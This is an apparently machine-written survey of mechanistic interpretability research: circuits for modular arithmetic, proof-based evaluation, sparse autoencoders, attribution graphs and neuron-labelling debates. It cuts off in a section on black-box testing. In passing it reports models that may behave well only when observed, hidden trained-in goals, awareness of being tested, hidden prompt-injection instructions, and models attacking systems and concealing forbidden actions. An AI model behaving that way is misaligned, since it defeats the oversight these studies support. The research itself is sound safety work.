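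The weights show that the network places numbers on circles. For a whole number k, it turns the number a into the point at angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and stores the point's coordinates, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). As a runs from 0 to 112, each coordinate traces a wave that repeats k times, so k is the wave's frequency. The attention mechanism and the neurons then combine the waves for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

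cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

This gives the point for a + b. Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = the sum over k of αₖcos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Each αₖ is a constant. The cosine of a whole number of turns is 1, its highest value, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose a is 100, b is 50 and each αₖ is 1. The correct answer is 150 − 113 = 37, and its score is 5. For the answer 38, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a score of −1.97. One frequency would not be enough, because with 14 alone the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. With all five, 45 scores 1.40 and the correct answer scores 5.

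Waves in the weights suggest this algorithm but don't prove that the network uses it, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. The loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. A simple formula using a single frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well. When the team replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

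Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which is fair if "fully" applies to the algorithm and not to the network. The other 79 neurons fit the formula less well. The equation for the scores explains 95% of their variation, and when the team used it in place of the real scores, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. The equation is therefore an excellent description of the mechanism, but the network only approximates it.

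The description also helped to explain grokking. The team tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network could do new sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers. However, the team could not predict when a jump would happen.

### Other algorithms for the same sums

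Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different method, which they call the Pizza. The network averages the two points on the circle and uses the midpoint. They use the name Clock for the method described above.

On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both equal 4 modulo 12, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre towards 2 o'clock. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is nearest to. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with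 three circles it got 91.4%.

The two methods produce different scores. The Pizza also multiplies each cosine by |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two points get further apart. In a network whose attention the team had fixed at constant values, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. As the team strengthened the attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock.

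Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had clearly circular representations, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study. Their threshold for "circular" was strict, and many of the networks had artificially weakened attention. Even so, the field's standard example of a fully described network may not be typical of networks that learn the same task.

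Researchers can also miss a description by looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency when they were analysed with waves suited to addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that only a few frequencies matter when the waves are suited to multiplication, and that the network multiplies by adding logarithms.

This works because, modulo 7 for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 12 − 7 = 5. The case gives reason not to conclude that a network has no simple mechanism just because a picture of it looks tangled, as Wolfram did with his rule arrays.

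### Descriptions that shorten a proof

Removing and replacing parts of a network can give evidence that a description of it is good, but not a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge a description by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Running a small network on every input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A proof that uses a description of the mechanism can skip most of that computation, but it will guarantee a lower accuracy if the description is inaccurate.

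Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the network copies whatever it attends to. Given 10, 20, 30 and 31, it puts roughly three-quarters of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so it answers 31.

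The team wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These four show the trade-off between a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees:

| What the proof relies on | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Running every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The mechanism, with careful handling of errors | About 2 million | 70.2% |
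| The mechanism, with cruder handling of errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on the extreme cases, it is also right on the mixtures between them. The extreme cases contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one in the list, and one other. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it saves much more work by reusing intermediate results.

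The shorter proofs guarantee less because they must allow for the worst case in everything the description leaves out. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest should do little harm. But the weights are the product of several matrices. When the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

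The same effect appears in a simple sum. If 100 numbers are each wrong by 0.01, the total could be wrong by 1. If the errors have random signs, the total will usually be wrong by only about 0.1, but proving a bound below 1 requires proving something about the signs. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up.

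A guarantee of 70% means that the description can't rule out mistakes on the other 30% of lists, not that the description is 30% wrong. The measure seems to track faithfulness, since among proofs of the same length, those for networks that matched the description more closely tended to guarantee more. It also avoids the problem of rival descriptions, because two that support equally short and strong proofs are equally good by this standard. Its main limitation is that somebody must first define a correct answer for every input.

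### From weights to programs

A short program is also a complete description, in a form people already know how to read and test. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that extracts Python code from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. MIPS converts the network's internal states into a finite set of whole-number codes, then searches for simple logical or arithmetic rules that connect them. It solved 32 of 62 programming tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30 in total.

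*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. One operation selects positions in the text, another averages information from those positions, and a third transforms the result at each position.

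The method first translates the network exactly into a program. This requires the network to work just as well when a simpler linear step replaces the one that rescales its activations. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the program has 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes everything that hardly affects the output, leaving three lines that compute each character's share of the text and choose the largest. For a one-layer network that does the same task, the program started at 56 lines and ended as three lines equivalent to those from the four-layer network.

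The method works mainly on networks that have learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on texts shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 150 tokens. The method found a short program for 17 of the 22 tasks in which networks handled the longer texts, and for none of the six in which they did not.

Huang and colleagues attribute those six failures to the networks, which they think probably rely on shortcuts that no short program can reproduce. This is plausible, but the method also failed on five networks that did generalise, so a failure doesn't prove that no such program exists. The threshold for success is also far too low for finding rare faults, because a program counts as faithful if its answers match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

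### Circuits with provable guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces this kind of spot check with a proof. It uses a verification program to check whether a network and a proposed circuit, given the same input, can ever produce outputs that differ by more than a set amount. The check covers every input within a small distance of chosen examples. A second check covers every value that the parts left out of the circuit could take when the full network runs on such inputs.

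The difference mattered in their experiments on image networks, where a very small change to an input could make circuits found by ordinary sampling give different outputs from the network.

They also define four degrees of minimality, since a circuit that looks as small as possible may not be. Suppose a network with two inputs combines these six components by XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

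Two equal values cancel, so the output is just x₂. The circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃ also outputs x₂, and removing any one of the three breaks it. However, v₁ alone is enough, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other and can be removed together. A researcher who removed only one at a time might wrongly conclude that all three are essential.

These guarantees cover only small regions around particular images. Each check also requires solving a verification problem that is NP-hard in the worst case, and the number of checks needed to find a circuit in which every component is essential can grow with the square of the network's size.

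### Paying for legibility in advance

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. The circuit that matches quotation marks in Python code came from one such model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained these models at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

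On 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

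The most convincing evidence is a failure that Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit. The circuit closes a Python list with "]", or with "]]" if the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the whole text, and writes "]]" if the average is high enough. A very long list should therefore dilute the average, and when the researchers tried one, the model wrote "]" where it needed "]]". Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

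One of the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted shows how a network can avoid this problem. It also tracks nested brackets by averaging, but it compares the result with the start marker's share of the text. That share shrinks in proportion as the text grows, so the comparison stays correct.

A sparse model is more legible than a dense model of the same ability, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run. Better training methods and software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this type ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. These results are for one method, so they don't show how much extra computation legibility requires in general.

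Another option, which might take less compute, is to use sparse models to study dense ones. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. They suggest training sparse models on narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which would avoid the need to build an interpretable version of everything a model does.

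### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, no longer requires people to be able to understand the description. ARC's *Competing with sampling* argues that networks are in general too complex for that. It proposes explanations in a formal language, perhaps as long and unreadable as the weights. An algorithm uses these explanations to estimate the network's average behaviour, and ARC calls these estimates mechanistic estimates.

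The purpose is to find dangers too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the rate of each condition separately takes about three million in total. If the three conditions always occur together, however, the real rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An explanation would have to show from the network's structure that they don't.

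ARC's central conjecture is the Matching Sampling Principle. Averaging a network's outputs over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. According to the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation at most about as long as the weights. The full version requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

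ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, sampling suggests that it nearly always does. A mechanistic estimator with a default estimate of 0 would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs but keep estimating 0 for all the others until it had a reason to change. This seems perverse for an ordinary program but makes sense for a model that might behave well only when observed. ARC is betting that whenever a network does something consistently, there is a reason short enough to write down.

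Winer also describes the aim as breaking a large object into simple pieces that cannot "conspire", and gives the example of finding what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. One could estimate the fraction by factoring numbers chosen at random, but some of the work can be done without factoring. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so it always switches the count between even and odd. If even counts as +1 and odd as −1, the numbers 3, 6, 12 and 24 contribute −1, +1, −1 and +1, which cancel. Applying this to every such chain leaves about a third as many terms to add up. If the remaining terms behave like independent coin flips, the fraction should be very close to a half.

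ARC's main result so far concerns networks with random weights. If a neuron has weights 0.6, −1 and 0.8, no bias, and independent inputs that follow the standard normal distribution, its weighted sum has a variance of 0.36 + 1 + 0.64 = 2. A standard formula then gives the average of max(0, sum) as √2/√(2π), or about 0.56, so nobody has to run the neuron to find it.

Later layers are harder to analyze because their inputs depend on one another and no longer follow a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses each layer's cumulants, statistics that include averages, variances and more complicated correlations, to estimate those of the next layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks the estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. (An MLP is a plain layered network without attention.) ARC has also solved several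 purely mathematical problems of this type, including estimates for random 3-SAT puzzles.

A random network has learned nothing, though, so this is still far from the intended use. ARC accepts that its methods must handle trained networks to be of practical value. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests treating trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which the explanation would describe. Winer lists other things ARC still needs. It needs tools that record structure as training adds it to the weights, because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. It also needs a mathematical definition of a bad outcome and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which follow no simple formula.

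### What stands in the way of larger networks

In all these successes with trained networks, the researchers knew the correct answer to every sum, list or bracket problem, so they could guess at algorithms and check them. No such answer exists for "write a helpful reply", and nobody can prove that a network does this task accurately without a way to score its replies.

Most of these networks also learned only one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied, although it may contain simple programs for particular tasks. Gao and colleagues studied models trained on general Python code, but only on tasks with two possible answers.

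Researchers could check the descriptions because the networks were small. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because running every input would have been infeasible with longer lists. Researchers can't run every possible input through a large language model, so they can't compare a short proof with the result of doing so.

The work is also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, after software had isolated them. AI systems could do much of this work, but that alone would not stop small errors from adding up in a proof. It also would not help if capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, a possibility that Gao and colleagues take seriously. ARC's approach could still work in that case, because its explanations don't have to be simple.

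## How much of a large language model has been described

Researchers use different counts to measure how much of a large language model they have described, so there is no single figure. Some count the features they have found, others the neurons they can label or the prompts whose answers they can explain. A model can score well on one count and badly on another. Researchers also have to decide which parts of the model to describe before they start counting.

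### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to choose, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

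Suppose a layer has only two activations, which may be negative, and has to represent three features. It can spread their directions evenly around a circle:

French = (1, 0)

recipe = (−0.5, 0.87)

contract = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's measurement is the sum of each activation times the matching number in the feature's direction, with negative totals counted as zero. For a French novel, the layer's two activations are (1, 0). French then measures 1, and the other two features measure 0 because their totals are −0.5, so two activations are enough to distinguish three features. For a French recipe, the activations are the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and each of the recipe's two features measures only 0.5. For a text with all three features, the activations would be (0, 0), and every feature would measure 0.

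Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible because most features are rare. Features also interfere less in larger layers. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 3%, so a layer could hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference. But superposition makes single neurons hard to label. In the example, the second activation rises for recipes and falls for contracts, so neither word describes it.

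### Separating the features again

Researchers try to undo this mixing with sparse autoencoders. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder does two calculations:

f = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first turns x into a much longer list, f, in which each number is the strength of one candidate feature. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of D, in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this total as small as possible over a large collection of activations:

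(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to write the labels and then scores those labels.

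The copy is never perfect. An autoencoder that uses the three directions above for both calculations, with b and c set to zero, copies the French novel's (1, 0) exactly. But it computes the French recipe's two features at half strength, so it rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), half of the original activity. Real autoencoders lose information too. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's copies in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

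The part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct could be noise, features too rare for it to have learned (Olah's "dark matter"), or activity that does not consist of separate directions, and the size of the error does not show which. This is a serious problem for safety because an inspector who finds no feature for deception cannot tell whether the model has none or the autoencoder missed it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* concludes that superposition and the error in the best tools rule out very high confidence, even about a model that cannot deliberately hide anything.

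### Tracing one answer

Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show how features work together, rather than just list them. It introduced the graphs in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Each graph traces the computation from one prompt to one output. One finding was that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages (summarized in Willison, 2025).

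The researchers first build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which features take the place of neurons. To do this, they train a transcoder, which takes the neurons' input and predicts their output. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses many features with few active at once, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder could not replace the neurons because it only copies activity they have already produced. On its own, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore copy the attention pattern from the original model and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, and the corrections appear in the graph as unexplained contributions.

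Once attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. The researchers calculate these effects and draw the large ones as arrows in a graph. They then test the graph by changing features in the original model. In the Dallas example, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

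A more recent graph explains an odd mistake by Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" are already active while the model reads the question, before it has called the tool. The model's final answer draws on both this early result and the tool's output, but more on the early result.

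The graph makes it much less likely that the model planned to deceive the user, which someone reading only the transcript might have suspected. It does not show why the model relied more on its own result. Graphs of the original kind cannot show this because they take the attention pattern as given.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean they understood a quarter of the model, because they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and even a successful graph captures only a fraction of the computation on one prompt. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an AI agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer.

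### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons. Superposition remains unsolved, especially where a feature is spread over several layers, and the error of sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". Models also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models designed to be legible show no signs of becoming affordable at the largest sizes. As models use tools and work through more steps, a description of one prediction covers less and less of what they do.

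The Google DeepMind team had also spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. It had expected detectors built from an autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary detectors, but they mostly did not. The features were also of little use for removing knowledge from a model. They were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the way models represent whether they have information about a given person. But when researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead of using an autoencoder.

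It now picks a task with a measurable result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, and tries the simplest methods first. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts was the best way to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the search for near-complete understanding had been basically "useless" by comparison.

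Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim was once to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account has proved difficult, but gives more weight to new needs. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic wants ways to monitor it directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

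Both decisions are better evidence of the teams' priorities than of what is possible. Google DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and most values work that would be useful in two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon. It calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not rule out that it would succeed with more time. Still, these teams had more access to large models than almost anyone else and strong reasons to want the original plan to work, so their disappointment is good evidence that the methods of 2023 to 2025 were not close to producing a full description.

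### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the problem those methods were designed to solve mostly does not exist. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that *Zoom In* later used to introduce superposition, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdraws this interpretation because no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

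The image network InceptionV1 provides stronger evidence. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts. One neuron in a small network might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for them. This counts against the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run out of neurons, since the small versions should then have mixed concepts the most.

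This result bears on how much extra computation a legible model needs. OpenAI's sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones, but the changes to InceptionV1 were ordinary improvements that also happened to make it legible. However, InceptionV1 is an image recogniser and is far smaller than today's language models.

For language models, the contrast with earlier results is large. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, counts "poles" instead of whole neurons, because a neuron's activity can be positive or negative and the two may mean different things:

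| What the pole does | Estimated share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron, during training, builds on what it already detects to detect new things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

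A plausible explanation of a fully trained neuron is weak evidence, because some chain of associations can link almost any two topics. Observing the neuron at successive stages of training is a much better test, and Cammarata reports that the pattern holds in every case examined so far.

### From legible neurons to a legible model

The models, tools and criteria all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise does not measure progress on one fixed problem. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or several is a matter of judgement. In small samples of strong activations that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

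The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests neurons in other ways, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

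That test is easy to pass, because a description such as "Colorado" would separate passages about Denver from random passages even if the neuron responded only to ski resorts. In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron's activity token by token. After the neuron was switched off, the simulation restored 73% of the recoverable performance where the neuron had been strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic and argue only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions.

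Their figure for sparsity comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each needed for a token if loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At 50 lines to a page, one-line notes on the neurons the largest model needed for a single token would fill more than 5,700 pages.

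inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model. None of this shows that individual neurons are illegible, and the group has yet to publish its own test of the 90% figure. But it does show that legible neurons can still add up to an unmanageable description.

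A label can also miss what matters about a neuron if it describes only what activates the neuron and not what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", since the tool is John the Ripper, so the neuron looks polysemantic only if one ignores its effect on the output. An automatic label based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata's main claim.

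The choice of texts also matters, because researchers label a neuron using texts they already have, and a label that works on those texts may fail in the unexpected situations that worry them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters recalls that one of the original hopes for mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. It is also unknown how far Goodfire's results apply to the leading companies' closed models.

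Even perfect labels for every neuron would not fully describe a model's computation, because researchers would still have to show how its parts combine. The network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, for example, is hard to check even though anyone can say what each neuron does. Shone and Dunlap report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A count of labelled neurons also leaves out attention, which determines what information reaches them.

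Neurons are already useful without that step. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.

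### Reading internal activity as words

Other tools translate a model's activity into words without identifying its parts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces one such tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a given pattern of activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one output changes for a small change in one input. Anthropic's researchers calculated Jacobians for how a layer's activations at one position in a text affect the final layer at that position and every later one. They averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one table, J, per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, apply the model's usual last step to give every token a score, and take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

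When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. As it did so, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in its answer. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised that a web page contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that the patterns contribute to that reasoning.

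Averaging can hide an input's effect. In the XOR network, the slope is 1 when the inputs add up to less than 1 and −1 when they add up to more, so the slopes average to zero over a balanced set of cases, even though the inputs affect the output. The researchers average on purpose, to separate what the model is generally disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one context, but the lens may miss concepts whose effects depend heavily on context.

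The paper calls the lens an "imperfect tool" that captures the structure only approximately and incompletely. The lens works with concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the patterns it detects. A later version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Anthropic reports that this version picks up intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, but asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

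Other tools describe activations in whole sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, but the training needs examples with known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that doesn't need them. One copy of Claude explains an activation in writing, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the first copy for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation means.

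Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8. One of them helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its explanations repeatedly described the user as really being a Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

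The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one case, Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the explanation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, with some odd results, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

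The explanations also contain many false statements. When the model was reading a passage about Korean history, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors do not become rarer with more training. Statements are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text the model was reading against the text itself. They cannot do this for claims about what the model was planning or believed, so they confirm important ones with other methods, as they did with the attribution graph for 491.

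A deeper problem is that the tool is itself a large language model that nobody fully understands. It could infer a likely explanation from a few clues instead of reporting what the activation contains. It might also miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Even a perfect explanation would be only a small part of a mechanistic description, because it would cover what the activity represents at one point and not how the model computed it.

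These tools are also impractical to use on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each explanation is about 500 tokens long. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activity into text, but these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

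## What testing from the outside can establish

Most evidence about how large models behave still comes from black-box evaluation, which needs no theory of how the model works. Some laws and company policies now require it. But even a perfect test record supports only a limited conclusion, which depends on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all uses, and testers try n uses at random. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck, so the testers can rule out large values of p. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5%:

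(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

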